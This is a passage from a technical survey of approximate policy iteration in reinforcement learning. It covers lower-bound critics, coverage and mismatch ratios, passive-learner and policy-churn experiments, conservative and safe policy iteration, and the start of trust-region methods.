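where $s'$ is the next state and $\pi$ chooses the action $a'$. This is one real reward plus the critic's own estimate of what follows. The algorithm accepts only critics that satisfy the Bellman inequality, $f \le T_\pi f$, for every state and action. In the example with $a$ at −0.1, the inequality forces the value of "right" down to $0.9 \times (-0.1) + 0.1 \times 0 = -0.09$ or lower.

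The inequality makes the critic a lower bound on the true values, and the proof is short. Raising $f$ anywhere can never lower $T_\pi f$, so applying $T_\pi$ to both sides preserves the inequality:

$$f \le T_\pi f \le T_\pi^2 f \le T_\pi^3 f \le \cdots$$

After $m$ applications, the expression contains $m$ steps of real rewards plus an estimate multiplied by $\gamma^m$, which shrinks towards zero as $m$ grows. The sequence therefore converges to $Q^\pi$, and $f \le Q^\pi$ everywhere.

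This bound also holds after the greedy step. If $\pi'$ is greedy for $f$, it picks the action with the highest estimate in the next state, so $T_{\pi'} f \ge T_\pi f \ge f$. The same argument then gives $f \le Q^{\pi'}$, so a critic computed for the old policy is also a lower bound on the new policy's value. The proof does not depend on which states $\pi'$ visits, but it requires $T_\pi f \ge f$ for every state and action, including those without data. Checking this exactly requires the transition probabilities.

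In each round, the algorithm picks the critic farthest from the previous one, among those that satisfy the inequality and are nowhere lower than the previous critic. All these candidates lie below $Q^\pi$, so moving up brings the critic closer to $Q^\pi$. If the distance is a weighted sum of absolute differences, the farthest candidate is also the closest to $Q^\pi$. With a lookup table, the algorithm reduces to exact policy iteration.

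The update guarantees that the lower bound on the return never falls, but the true return still can. If a policy has a true return of 10 and a lower bound of 6, the next policy may have a true return of 7. An update can therefore reduce the true return by as much as the gap between the current policy's return and its lower bound, and the agent does not know how large that gap is.

The algorithm can also get stuck. Eshwar and colleagues give an example in which staying earns a reward of −1 per step, and jumping earns −2 and leads to a state that earns −10 per step forever. At $\gamma = 0.9$, staying has a value of −10 and jumping has a value of −92. The approximator has one adjustable number, $p$, and values staying at $p$ and jumping at $2p + 15$. The old policy always stays.

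| | Value of staying | Value of jumping | Greedy action | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | −10 | −92 | stay | −10 |
| Fit to the old policy's visits | −10 | −5 | jump | −92 |
| Reliable Policy Iteration | −57.5 | −100 | stay | −10 |

The ordinary fit gives the exact value of staying but overestimates jumping by 87. Reliable Policy Iteration starts from $p = -57.5$ and never changes it, because no other value satisfies its constraints. Its critic is off by 47.5 in the states the agent visits, but it correctly ranks staying above jumping. Staying is optimal here, but in another task the same deadlock could keep the agent on a poor policy.

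The experiments give Reliable Policy Iteration moderate support. One tests it on an inventory problem with 2,500 state-action pairs, using a linear critic with 75 random features, over 100 runs. The latest version of the paper reports that it learned fastest and had the best average final return. Two rival methods that mix old and greedy policies had critics much closer to the true returns but did not produce better policies. In the October 2025 version, Eshwar and colleagues report final returns of about 860 for Reliable Policy Iteration, 860 and 850 for the two mixing methods, and 660 for a greedy method prone to overestimation, so the lead over the mixing methods is mostly in speed. A second task, a walk along a chain of 50 states, is weak evidence because the order of the methods changed between versions of the paper.

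Eshwar and colleagues modified DDPG, a standard deep-learning algorithm for continuous actions, by penalizing violations of the inequality, and tested it on simulated robots. Over five runs each, the final return rose from 200 to 320 on a two-legged walker and from 565 to 632 on a running cheetah. On a four-legged ant it rose from 183 to 208, well within the variation between runs. The critic's estimates mostly stayed below the measured returns. The proof does not cover this version because the algorithm checks the inequality only on sampled data and aims to satisfy it 75% of the time.

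### Avoiding decline and reaching the optimum

An agent can avoid any decline by never changing its policy. Getting close to an optimal policy $\pi^*$ is harder, because the agent needs information about the states that $\pi^*$ visits. Kakade and Langford express this with a mismatch ratio. If no policy has an average advantage above $\varepsilon$ on the states that $\pi$ visits, then

$$V^{\pi^*}(s_0) - V^\pi(s_0) \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}\,\max_s \frac{d^{\pi^*}(s)}{d^\pi(s)}.$$

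By the performance difference lemma, the gap on the left is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the best available advantage in each state, averaged over the visits of $\pi^*$. Those advantages are never negative, so this average is at most the ratio times the average over the visits of $\pi$.

Suppose the agent in the two-decision example always goes left, and would play $b$ if it ever reached $s_1$. Going right is then worth 0 under its policy, so no change has a positive advantage in the one state it visits, and $\varepsilon = 0$. The agent is safe with this policy but earns 0.50 forever, while the optimal policy earns 0.60. The ratio is infinite because the agent never visits $s_1$.

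Eshwar and colleagues need a similar condition to prove that a more cautious variant of their algorithm gets close to optimal. Every policy along the way must give at least a share $\Delta$ of its visits to each state and action that the optimal policy uses. Their bound on the number of rounds grows as $1/\Delta^2$, so a share ten times smaller makes the bound a hundred times larger.

These shares can get very small. Kakade and Langford describe a chain of $n$ states with the goal at the right-hand end. Two of the three actions move the agent left and one moves it right. If the agent chooses at random, getting from the first state to the second takes 3 steps on average. Each later advance takes 3 steps more than twice the previous one (9, then 21, then 45), because the agent usually moves left and has to repeat earlier advances. Reaching the goal takes $3(2^n - n - 1)$ steps on average, which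 for 50 states is about $3 \times 10^{15}$, or more than a century at a million steps per second.

Until the agent reaches the goal, a critic that values everything at zero fits all its data. Near the start, the random policy's true value is also almost zero, because it has a negligible chance of reaching the goal before discounting wipes out the reward. But the critic's estimates give the agent no reason to prefer moving right. Kakade and Langford make the same point about gradient methods, where a gradient estimate of zero is accurate in size but gives no information about direction. If runs could start from any of the 50 states with equal probability, each state would get at least $(1-\gamma)/50$ of the visits, and at $\gamma = 0.99$ the mismatch ratio could not exceed 5,000.

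## Experiments where value estimates fail on a policy's own states

Most of the examples so far assume an error in the critic. In the four-state chain from *Policy Iteration for Factored MDPs*, the error comes from fitting the values. Action R moves the agent one state to the right with probability 0.9 and one to the left with probability 0.1, and L does the reverse. The agent alternates between the policies RRRR and LLLL. States 1 and 2 give a reward of 1 per step, and states 0 and 3 give nothing. The approximator is a parabola, which has three adjustable numbers to fit four values, so it usually can't match all of them.

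The table shows the policy RRRR at $\gamma = 0.9$, with each parabola fitted directly to the true values. (Koller and Parr fit theirs to the Bellman equation instead, and get the same ranking.)

| State | Share of time under RRRR | True value | Fit weighted by visits | Fit with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 2.57 | 3.03 | 2.62 |
| 1 | 0.011 | 2.89 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| 2 | 0.099 | 2.04 | 2.06 | 2.18 |
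| 3 | 0.889 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.92 |

The weighted fit is off by an average of 0.004 over RRRR's own visits. But it overestimates the value of state 0 by 0.46, enough to rank state 0 above state 1 and make LLLL the greedy policy. LLLL spends 89% of its time in state 0, so the same fit is off by an average of 0.42 over LLLL's visits. RRRR and LLLL each collect a reward on 11% of steps, while the optimal policy, RRLL, collects one on 90%.

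The equally weighted fit is about fourteen times less accurate than the weighted one over RRRR's visits, but it leads to the optimal policy. Equal weighting is practical here because there are only four states. In a large problem, an agent cannot sample all states evenly, and most of them may be irrelevant to any good policy.

A cubic curve can pass through all four values, so it would also have solved the problem. Deep networks have far more capacity than a parabola, so do they avoid the failure?

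### Two learners with the same data

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with pairs of agents that learn to play Atari games. The "active" agent plays and learns as usual. The "passive" agent has the same network architecture but different random starting weights, and trains on the same batches of the active agent's data in the same order. It plays only when the experimenters measure its score. The design follows a 1963 psychology experiment by Held and Hein, in which two young animals saw the same scenes but only the one that controlled the movement learned to see properly.

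The passive agent generally failed to learn well from data that were good enough for its twin. Across 57 games, after 100 million steps, the two agents' greedy actions differed in more than 75% of the states in the data. Their estimates were similar for the actions that the active agent usually took, and less similar for the others. In about 12 of the games, the passive agent strongly overestimated some values, and the overestimates grew as training went on. (The disagreement alone is weak evidence of failure, because several actions in a game often have nearly the same value.)

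Ostrovski and colleagues then varied the set-up to find the cause. One possible cause was bootstrapping, the common practice of training a critic towards targets that include its own estimates, which can spread errors from one state to another.

| Change to the set-up | Effect on the passive agent |
|---|---|
| It trains towards the active agent's targets | Overestimation disappears, but most of the gap in score remains |
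| It makes more updates on the same data | The gap grows |
| It copies the active network's estimates for all actions | The gap shrinks greatly, and closes in some games |
| The active agent takes more random actions | The gap shrinks, relative to the active agent's score |
| The game sometimes repeats the previous action | No substantial change |
| It trains only the last layer, and shares the rest with the active agent | The gap closes |

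So bootstrapping amplifies the errors but does not cause the failure by itself, and more training does not help. Lack of capacity cannot explain the failure either, since the active agent succeeds with the same network. Performance improves when the agent takes random actions but not when the game randomly repeats actions, which suggests that the data lack alternative actions and not just variety. Copying the active agent's estimates probably helps for the same reason, since it supplies values for actions that are rare in the data.

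### A good agent that forgets how to play

In the "forked" version of the experiment, the experimenters train an agent normally for a while and then copy it. The original stops learning but keeps playing, and the copy trains on the original's data. Although the copy starts with the weights of a good player and the data come from exactly the policy it starts with, its performance decayed rapidly in all but the easiest games.

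Ostrovski and colleagues tested whether the learning rule was at fault, since the agents' usual rule takes a maximum over estimated values and so tends to pick out overestimates. They replaced it with SARSA, whose targets use the action the frozen policy actually took next, and separately with ordinary regression on the returns that followed each action, which involves no bootstrapping. In both cases the copy only had to evaluate the frozen policy, and its error on that policy's data became small. But when it acted on its estimates, its performance collapsed as badly as with the usual rule. When the regression started from fresh weights, the resulting policy never did better than random play.

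This is a single round of approximate policy iteration under unusually good conditions, with a strong policy and unlimited data from it. If the values had been exact, acting greedily on them could not have lowered the return. Ostrovski and colleagues conclude that the data used to evaluate a policy in this setting should overlap more with the states and actions of the resulting policy than with those of the policy being evaluated.

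In another test, both agents played, and the passive one trained on a mixture of their data. The gap between their scores fell substantially when 10–20% of the mixture was the passive agent's own data, and disappeared at 50%.

A collapse in these experiments can involve two kinds of error, and the fall in score doesn't show how much each contributed. The critic may overrate a rarely tried action in a familiar state. Taking that action may then lead the agent to unfamiliar states, where the critic's estimates for *every* action are poor. The tests with random actions suggest that misjudged actions start the collapse, but random actions also bring new states into the data.

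### Unfamiliar actions and unfamiliar states

In *MAD-TD*, Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues (2024) isolated the error on actions by keeping the states fixed and changing only the action. They used a simulated walking dog, held back 5% of the agent's experience from training, and reset the simulator to the held-back states at regular intervals. The current policy chose an action in each state, and the simulator produced the outcome. The critic's loss was higher on held-back data than on training data, and highest on the current policy's actions in the held-back states. This happened even though the agent was still collecting new data and used standard safeguards against overestimation. The overestimation grew with more updates per step of experience.

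The loss here is a one-step error, the difference between the critic's estimate and the reward plus its estimate for the next step. It shows that the critic is inconsistent, but not how far its values are from true returns. *Posterior-Averaged Bellman Flow Matching for Distributional Critics* (2026) compares values with returns more directly on a puzzle task. The experiment blends an action from the data with a random one, in six proportions from 0 to 100%, takes the blended action, and then follows the policy. The average return over 64 such runs serves as the true value. Across the six proportions, the critic's error had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the disagreement between two separately trained critics, which means the two rankings differ by one swap of neighbours. An agent can measure this disagreement without knowing the true values, but one task is weak evidence that it works as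 a general warning sign.

The best recent evidence on unfamiliar states comes from *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025). They repeated the tandem design on 31 tasks with DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment and trains its policy inside that model. The passive agents again fell behind on many tasks. In a maze, the team counted how often the training data included each place along an agent's final route. The median count was 650 for the active agent and 37 for its passive partner, which had trained on the same data. The passive agents had gone to places that the data barely covered, where the model's predictions were much worse.

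Chen and colleagues measured the error of the environment model, not the critic, and they note that a large model error does not always hurt performance. They also gave some passive agents an exact copy of the active agent's model throughout training. The gap between passive and active agents shrank to almost nothing on one hopping task but stayed large on a four-legged one, so the model's errors can't be the whole explanation. Their results strongly supported the 2021 finding about self-generated data. Passive agents needed only about 10% self-generated data to match the active agent, and less than 6% on average when they collected it only after their model's error rose on their own routes.

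### How fast a greedy policy changes

Deep networks blur the line between the two steps of policy iteration, evaluation and improvement, because an update on a few examples also changes the network's output for other inputs. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) found that a single update on 32 transitions changed an Atari agent's greedy action in roughly 10% of all states. They asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates such a change would take, and the median answer was 1,000.

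Most of this change is probably not improvement. In Pong, the greedy action was still changing in about 5% of states per update after the score had stopped rising. Shifting data are not the main cause, because the churn continued in the forked set-up, where the data come from one frozen policy. It also continued when the network learned from actual returns instead of bootstrapped targets. It dropped sharply only when all but the last layer of the network stopped learning. A method that widens the gaps between action values also reduced it.

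Churn helps to explain why the forked agents collapse. Even if an agent starts with a good policy and accurate values for it, each update changes some of its choices in states that were not in the batch. In ordinary training, the agent soon acts on those choices and sees the results, but a passive agent never does. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes a similar loop in agents with separate value and policy networks. Unintended changes in the values alter what the policy learns, and unintended changes in the policy alter what the critic has to estimate. (The loop can also do harm when the agent collects its own data, as Sandhu and Parr found in a small grid world.)

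But the churn that ruins a passive learner also gives an active one some of the data it needs. When Schaul and colleagues removed the deliberate random actions from an Atari agent, it often learned just as well, because its constantly changing greedy policy tried enough different actions. When they also had it act with a rarely updated copy of its network, performance often collapsed.

### Fine-tuning a pretrained agent

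Many agents learn first from a fixed dataset and then from their own experience. The switch exposes the critic to the policy's own states and actions, often for the first time, and can reveal underestimates as well as overestimates. *Cal-QL* (2023) examined critics pretrained to give deliberately low value estimates. Once the agent began learning from its own experience, the returns from actions much worse than the pretrained policy's could still exceed those estimates. The agent then switched to the worse actions and lost part of what it had learned.

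In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when the agent discards the old dataset at the switch to online fine-tuning. On a simulated kitchen task, two of three standard methods fell to almost 0% success and did not recover. The critic's one-step error on the new data stayed small, but its values for that data kept falling. The targets for the new data included the critic's estimates for unfamiliar actions, which pretraining had left very low, and each update carried those low values into the estimates for the new data. A small one-step error therefore does not show that the critic's values are accurate.

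Zhou and colleagues propose a fix that resembles the tandem result. Before any updates, the agent runs its frozen pretrained policy for 5,000 steps and adds the results to its training data. In their experiments, this prevented the lasting collapse, even without the old dataset.

The damage from a critic's error also depends on how strongly the policy responds to the critic. In *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching*, Dong, Lee and colleagues (2026) analyse policies formed by multiplying a pretrained policy's action probabilities by $e^{\beta q}$ and rescaling them to sum to one, where $q$ is the critic's value estimate and a larger $\beta$ means a stronger response. They show that if the critic is off by at most $\varepsilon$, the resulting policy differs from the one the true values would give by at most $\tfrac12(e^{2\beta\varepsilon}-1)$ in total variation.

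Only the bound grows exponentially, although they describe the amplification itself as exponential. The largest possible difference is $\tanh(\beta\varepsilon/2)$, which rises roughly in proportion to $\beta\varepsilon$ and then levels off at 1. For an error of 0.1, it is 0.05 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.46 at $\beta = 10$. A difference of 0.46 is still enough to send an agent to new states. In their experiments with a simulated robot arm, two methods with a fixed $\beta$ fell from over 80% success to almost zero. The training loss also rose above $10^{20}$, so numerical breakdown may have contributed to the drop.

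### When a planner collects the data

TD-MPC2, a widely used method for controlling simulated robots, collects data with a planner but trains its critic to estimate the value of a separate policy network, which is usually weaker. At each step, the planner simulates many short sequences of actions in a learned model and adds the critic's estimate for the state where each one ends. It then carries out the first action of the best sequence. The critic's training data therefore include little of what the policy network would do.

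In *TD-M(PC)²*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the critic's estimates with the returns the policy network earned over 100 episodes. The critic overestimated the returns by 15% on a simple hopping robot and by 231% on a trotting dog. On two humanoid tasks, where each action has 61 components, it overestimated them by 746% and 2,159%. The tasks differ in many ways besides the number of action components. On the harder tasks, the error did not fade with training.

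An ordinary greedy agent would visit the overrated states and discover the mistake. A planner can avoid them because it looks ahead and finds better real rewards elsewhere, as Lin and colleagues illustrate with a six-state example. Because the planner avoids these states, the critic's error goes uncorrected, and it can mislead the planner too if the agent later starts from a different state. *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (2025) likewise treats the performance gap between TD-MPC2's planner and its policy network as a sign of inaccurate values.

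Value estimates can also be too low. *Dream-MPC* (2026) tested TD-MPC2's critic on the actions of a much stronger policy on a dog-running task. A critic trained without the planner's data greatly underestimated the returns and predicted almost the same value for every episode. Training with the planner's data made the errors much smaller, especially in low-return regions. Some of the gap may not be error, because the critic estimates what its own weaker policy would earn after each action. But this does not easily explain why the critic trained without the planner's data gave good and bad episodes nearly the same value.

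## Mixing the old policy with the new one

A greedy update can change the agent's choice in every state at once. Conservative policy iteration, which Kakade and Langford introduced in 2002, goes only a small part of the way:

$$\pi'(a\mid s) = (1-\alpha)\,\pi(a\mid s) + \alpha\,\bar\pi(a\mid s).$$

Here $\bar\pi$ is a candidate policy, usually the greedy policy for the critic, and the weight $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. At each step, the agent follows the candidate with probability $\alpha$ and the old policy otherwise. With $\alpha = 0.01$, it follows the candidate about once in a hundred steps, usually from a state the old policy would have visited anyway.

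### The algorithm

Whether a candidate is worth mixing in depends on its policy advantage, which is the average advantage of its actions over the *old* policy's visits:

$$A = \sum_s d^\pi(s)\sum_a \bar\pi(a\mid s)\,A^\pi(s,a).$$

The agent can measure this before it changes anything. Given a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and a largest reward $R$, the algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Find a candidate $\bar\pi$, for instance by fitting a critic to the old policy's data and acting greedily on it.
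2. Run the old policy to get an estimate $\hat A$ of the policy advantage that is accurate to within $\varepsilon/3$.
3. If $\hat A$ is below $2\varepsilon/3$, stop and keep the old policy.
4. Otherwise, mix in the candidate with weight $\alpha = (1-\gamma)(\hat A - \varepsilon/3)/(4R)$ and return to step 1.

For step 2, the agent samples a state from the old policy's visits, takes an action chosen uniformly at random from those available, and then follows the old policy. The return after that action is an estimate of its value. $\hat A$ is the average of many such returns, each weighted by how much more often the candidate takes the action than the old policy does. Because the choice is uniform, the agent also tries actions the old policy never takes.

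The critic plays no part in step 2, so an update can be safe even if the critic is badly wrong. The critic's accuracy does affect how good the final policy is, because a poor critic leads to poor candidates with small or negative measured advantages, and the algorithm then stops early. If the critic's largest error in each state, averaged over the old policy's visits, is below $\varepsilon/2$, then with high probability the algorithm stops only when no candidate has a policy advantage of $2\varepsilon$ or more.

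### The improvement theorem

In Kakade and Langford's units, where no value exceeds $R$, let $m$ be the largest size of the candidate's average advantage in any single state. Then for every $\alpha$,

$$V^{\pi'}(s_0) - V^\pi(s_0) \;\ge\; \frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\left(A - \frac{2\alpha\gamma m}{1-\gamma(1-\alpha)}\right).$$

The proof applies the performance difference lemma to the mixture and counts how often the candidate has acted. When the agent follows the old policy, the expected advantage is zero, because a policy's advantages average to zero over its own actions in every state. Only the candidate's decisions contribute, and the candidate acts with probability $\alpha$ at each step.

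Let $c_t$ be the number of times the agent has followed the candidate before time $t$. This number is zero with probability $(1-\alpha)^t$. In that case, the agent has followed only the old policy, so its state at time $t$ has the old policy's distribution. If the state had that distribution at every time step, the discounted sum of advantages would be $\alpha A/(1-\gamma)$, the first term of the bound.

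In the remaining runs, the agent has followed the candidate at least once and could be in any state. The candidate's average advantage there is at least $-m$, and under the old policy's distribution it would have been at most $m$. The two differ by at most $2m$, so the loss at time $t$ is at most $2\alpha m\,[1-(1-\alpha)^t]$. The discounted sum of these losses gives the penalty.

For small $\alpha$, the probability $1-(1-\alpha)^t$ is close to $\alpha t$, so the penalty grows with $\alpha^2$. It grows with the square because the candidate must act twice to do harm, first to take the agent off the old policy's path and then to choose badly where it ends up. Halving a small $\alpha$ therefore halves the gain but cuts the penalty to about a quarter. If $A$ is positive, a small enough $\alpha$ guarantees an improvement.

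Kakade and Langford report a two-state example in which the bound is exact for every $\alpha$, so a better guarantee requires more information than $A$ and $m$.

### How small the step is

The agent seldom knows $m$, so Kakade and Langford replace it with $R$. They also round the penalty up, which leaves

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\left(A - \frac{2\alpha R}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\alpha$ to zero gives the recommended step, and putting that step back into the bound gives the guaranteed gain:

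$$\alpha = \frac{(1-\gamma)A}{4R}, \qquad V^{\pi'}(s_0) - V^\pi(s_0) \ge \frac{A^2}{8R}.$$

The policy advantage cannot exceed $R$, so $\alpha$ cannot exceed $(1-\gamma)/4$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ this limit is 0.0025, however good the candidate is. Even at that limit, there is a 78% chance that the agent never follows the candidate in its first hundred steps. A more typical policy advantage of $0.1R$ gives $\alpha = 0.00025$ and a guaranteed gain of $0.00125R$.

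The same formula limits the number of rounds. The algorithm updates only when $\hat A \ge 2\varepsilon/3$, so each update gains at least $\varepsilon^2/(72R)$. Since the value cannot rise above $R$, the algorithm stops after at most $72R^2/\varepsilon^2$ requests for a candidate. This limit does not depend on the number of states, but it is 28,800 for a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of 5% of $R$. Estimating $A$ in each round takes about 1.6 million runs under the standard inequality that Kakade and Langford use, with two actions and a 5% overall chance of failure.

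The guarantee also depends on where the runs start. Kakade and Langford let the agent restart from a distribution of states spread widely enough to avoid stalls like the one on the 50-state chain. The guarantee is then that the average return from those restart states will rise. The return from the task's real starting state can still fall, and they say that in general no update rule can be sure of raising both. They suggest including the real starting state among the restarts, but do not work out a guarantee for it.

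### The two-decision example

In the two-decision example, the critic overrates $b$, so the candidate goes right and plays $b$, and earns nothing. The old policy earns 0.5004. With weight $\alpha$, the mixture goes left with probability $0.99(1-\alpha)$, and in $s_1$ it plays $a$ with probability $0.9(1-\alpha)$. Its return is

$$(1-\alpha)(0.5004 + 0.5346\,\alpha) = 0.5004 + 0.0342\,\alpha - 0.5346\,\alpha^2.$$

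The coefficient 0.0342 is the candidate's policy advantage. The squared term comes from episodes in which the candidate makes both decisions, taking the agent to $s_1$ and then choosing $b$ there.

| Weight $\alpha$ | Return | Change from the old policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5007 | +0.0003 |
| 0.032 | 0.5009 | +0.0005 |
| 0.064 | 0.5004 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.4859 | −0.0145 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.5004 |

The return peaks near $\alpha = 0.032$, and the mixture is worse than the old policy when $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.064. The best policy has a return of 0.60, which is 0.0996 higher than the old policy's, but the mixture achieves at most about half a percent of that gain.

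Mixing at each decision is essential here. If the agent instead chose one policy at the start of each episode and kept to it, every positive $\alpha$ would lower the return, because the candidate alone has a return of zero.

Good candidates also get a small step. A correct critic would propose going right and playing $a$, which is the best policy, yet its policy advantage on the old visits is 0.0402, hardly more than the disastrous candidate's 0.0342. Suppose the agent knows only that no advantage exceeds 0.6 in size. The counting argument, applied to two steps without discounting, then gives a weight of 0.014 for the disastrous candidate and 0.017 for the best policy. The true gains are about 0.0004 and 0.0007. The old policy visits $s_1$ too rarely for the method to distinguish the two candidates, so it has to give them nearly the same weight.

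The update does give the next critic more data on $b$, the action whose value the current critic gets wrong, and the return doesn't include this benefit. At $\alpha = 0.032$ the agent plays $b$ in about 0.54% of episodes instead of 0.1%, which provides about five times as much data. If the critic still proposed the same candidate, the candidate's measured advantage would now be zero and the algorithm would stop.

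### Measuring the difference between the policies

The recommended step assumes that the candidate disagrees with the old policy everywhere and that its advantages are as extreme as they can be. Pirotta and co-authors removed these assumptions in 2013 with safe policy iteration, which Metelli, Pirotta and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Policy Iteration*, extended. With values no longer multiplied by $1-\gamma$, the 2021 version of the step is

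$$\alpha = \frac{(1-\gamma)A}{\gamma\,D\,S},$$

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. $D$ is the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' action probabilities, averaged over the old policy's visits. $S$ is the gap between the candidate's highest and lowest average advantage in any two states. For rewards up to 1, the product $DS$ is at most $4/(1-\gamma)$, and putting in that maximum gives Kakade and Langford's step again, apart from a factor of $\gamma$ that they round up to 1. As the policy approaches the candidate, $D$ shrinks and the steps get longer, until the agent can adopt the candidate outright. Conservative policy iteration never takes a full step and so only approaches the optimum in the limit.

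When the values are exact, cautious updates only slow improvement. On a chain of 50 states with $\gamma = 0.9$, for example, exact policy iteration found the optimal policy in one round, while safe policy iteration took 44 rounds and conservative policy iteration improved very slowly.

$S$ is hard to estimate because it is a maximum over all states, including those the old policy hardly ever visits. Metelli and colleagues note that an accurate estimate takes many samples, so when they work from samples, they go back to a worst-case limit on the values and keep only the measured difference between the policies. The agent then needs an accurate estimate of only the policy advantage, as in the original algorithm.

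They also give each state its own weight, which is zero wherever the candidate's advantage is negative. In the two-decision example this would be ideal. The agent would go right more often, keep its old policy in $s_1$ instead of switching to $b$, and gain up to 0.0396. But this requires knowing that $b$ is bad in $s_1$, which the critic gets wrong. The sampled version estimates the candidate's advantage in *every* state by running each action from each state many times. This needs a simulator that can start in any state, and it again requires the worst-case accuracy that averaging over old visits was meant to avoid.

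The drawback appears even on the four-state chain. The results are averages over ten runs at $\gamma = 0.5$ with a tolerance of 0.05, where the best possible return is 1.80.

| Method | Rounds | Final return | Transitions per round | Transitions in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative policy iteration | 262 | 1.59 | 1.9 million | 507 million |
| Safe policy iteration, one weight | 16.5 | 1.60 | 1.9 million | 32 million |
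| Safe policy iteration, a weight per state | 15 | 1.80 | 13.3 million | 199 million |

For a grid world of 25 cells, Metelli and colleagues used far fewer samples than the theory prescribes, because following it would have meant comparing about $10^{15}$ candidates. The guarantee therefore no longer applied, but the methods still improved without the large swings of plain approximate policy iteration.

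Another test used the four-state chain with a critic limited to three adjustable numbers per action. Plain approximate policy iteration again alternated between two poor policies. Conservative policy iteration moved slowly towards the optimum, and safe policy iteration reached it. Mixing with a fixed weight of 0.5 also reached it, very quickly, although no theorem supports a weight that large.

### Critic error in the bound

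*A Fast and Reliable Policy Improvement Algorithm* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and Wright, 2016) also varies the size of the change from state to state, but its guarantee accounts for the critic's error. The method changes the action probabilities a lot where the estimated values differ a lot, and only slightly where they are close. The guaranteed gain shrinks if the critic underestimates the value of the starting state. It also shrinks as the critic's inconsistency, averaged over the *new* policy's visits, grows. An estimate is inconsistent if it lies outside the range the critic predicts by looking one step ahead.

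Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues control this error by estimating values while the new policy runs. At each state the agent reaches, it simulates the old policy from that state and then computes its new action probabilities, so the estimates are made at the states the new policy visits. But after several updates, simulating the old policy requires further simulations at every step, and the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of updates. For longer sequences of updates, they instead fit a critic to the states the previous policy visited, so the estimates may again be inaccurate at the states the new policy visits.

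The method solved a 50-state chain in under ten rounds when given exact values. It has two restrictions that conservative policy iteration doesn't: it cannot improve a policy that always takes the same action in each state, and its analysis assumes that rewards don't depend on the action.

Eshwar and colleagues also mix policies in the cautious variant of Reliable Policy Iteration, but their critic must still satisfy the Bellman inequality in every state.

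### Larger steps in practice

The original step is slow. Scherrer (2014), in *Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes*, tried it on a problem with 100 states, and it took several million rounds to stop. He left it out of his main experiments and used two faster versions. One fixes $\alpha$ at 0.1, and the other repeatedly doubles the safe step and searches among the results for a good one.

He compared these with plain approximate policy iteration on about 800 randomly generated problems, using a noisy linear critic with one feature for every ten states. The plain method was the most erratic and had the worst average performance. The line search usually converged in fewer than ten rounds and the fixed weight took much longer, but both reached about the same average performance. The differences between methods nearly vanished in problems where each action could lead to many states, probably because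 the policies then visited similar states. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues point out that neither a larger weight nor the line search has a guarantee.

In Scherrer's theory, the slow method's error bound depends on how well the training states cover those that an *optimal* policy visits. The bound for plain approximate policy iteration depends on coverage of the states that any sequence of policies could reach, and it can be infinitely worse. But the slow method's number of rounds grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$ instead of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

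The best method in his experiments, policy search by dynamic programming, gets nearly the same bound without the slow steps. It keeps a list of policies and adds each new one at the front, so the new policy chooses only the first action and the earlier ones choose the rest, from newest to oldest. The critic estimates the value of following the existing list, which is what the agent will do after the new policy's one action. Whatever states that action leads to, the agent will follow the same policies there that the critic evaluated. In the two-decision example, the method chooses what to do in $s_1$ before choosing whether to go there.

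The training states come from a distribution fixed in advance, which must cover the states the optimal policy visits. The list grows with every round. The bound limits the final distance from the optimum but does not guarantee that each update is safe. All of Scherrer's comparisons assume that every method gets a candidate within $\varepsilon$ of greedy on average over its own training states. He acknowledges that this may be harder for some methods than for others.

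### Deep Conservative Policy Iteration

Vieillard, Pietquin and Geist (2019) first combined conservative policy iteration with neural networks in *Deep Conservative Policy Iteration*, which adds it to DQN, a deep-learning agent known for playing Atari games. An exact mixture requires storing every earlier candidate, so they train a second network to imitate the mixture. The critic learns from a replay buffer of experience collected by earlier policies. Vieillard and colleagues state that the original guarantees no longer hold, partly because the data do not come from running the current policy.

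The weight also depends on the critic. It is proportional to the critic's predicted policy advantage divided by its largest value or largest advantage, with a hand-tuned constant of proportionality. Overestimating this policy advantage can therefore make the step longer. In the two-decision example, the critic that values $b$ at 1 predicts a policy advantage of 0.0432, although real runs would give 0.0342.

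On Cartpole, a simple pole-balancing task, the agent averaged about 480 points out of 500 over 50 runs, with a standard deviation of around 20. DQN averaged about 300, with a standard deviation of about 200, but Vieillard and colleagues had not tuned DQN for the task. Learning was stable but slow with a fixed weight of 0.001, and larger fixed weights made it faster but less stable.

The new agent beat DQN on 15 of 20 Atari games, with five runs per game, but unlike on Cartpole, its learning was no steadier. These results are weak evidence for the theory because the agent scored better on Atari when it acted greedily on the critic, and the reported scores are from that version. The conservative policy shaped the critic's training targets but did not choose the actions, so the gains cannot come from keeping the agent near its old states in the way the theorem describes.

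Mixing is also awkward for continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints. Trust-region methods such as TRPO and PPO also take small steps, but they do it by limiting how much the action probabilities can change, so a single network can represent each new policy.

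## Trust regions and clipped updates

Schulman and colleagues introduced trust-region policy optimization (TRPO) in 2015. Its guarantee extends the counting argument behind conservative policy iteration from mixture policies to any new policy.

### The surrogate objective

TRPO takes the performance difference lemma and puts the old policy's visits in place of the new policy's:

$$L(\pi') = V^\pi(s_0) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d^\pi(s)\sum_a \pi'(a\mid s)\,A^\pi(s,a).$$

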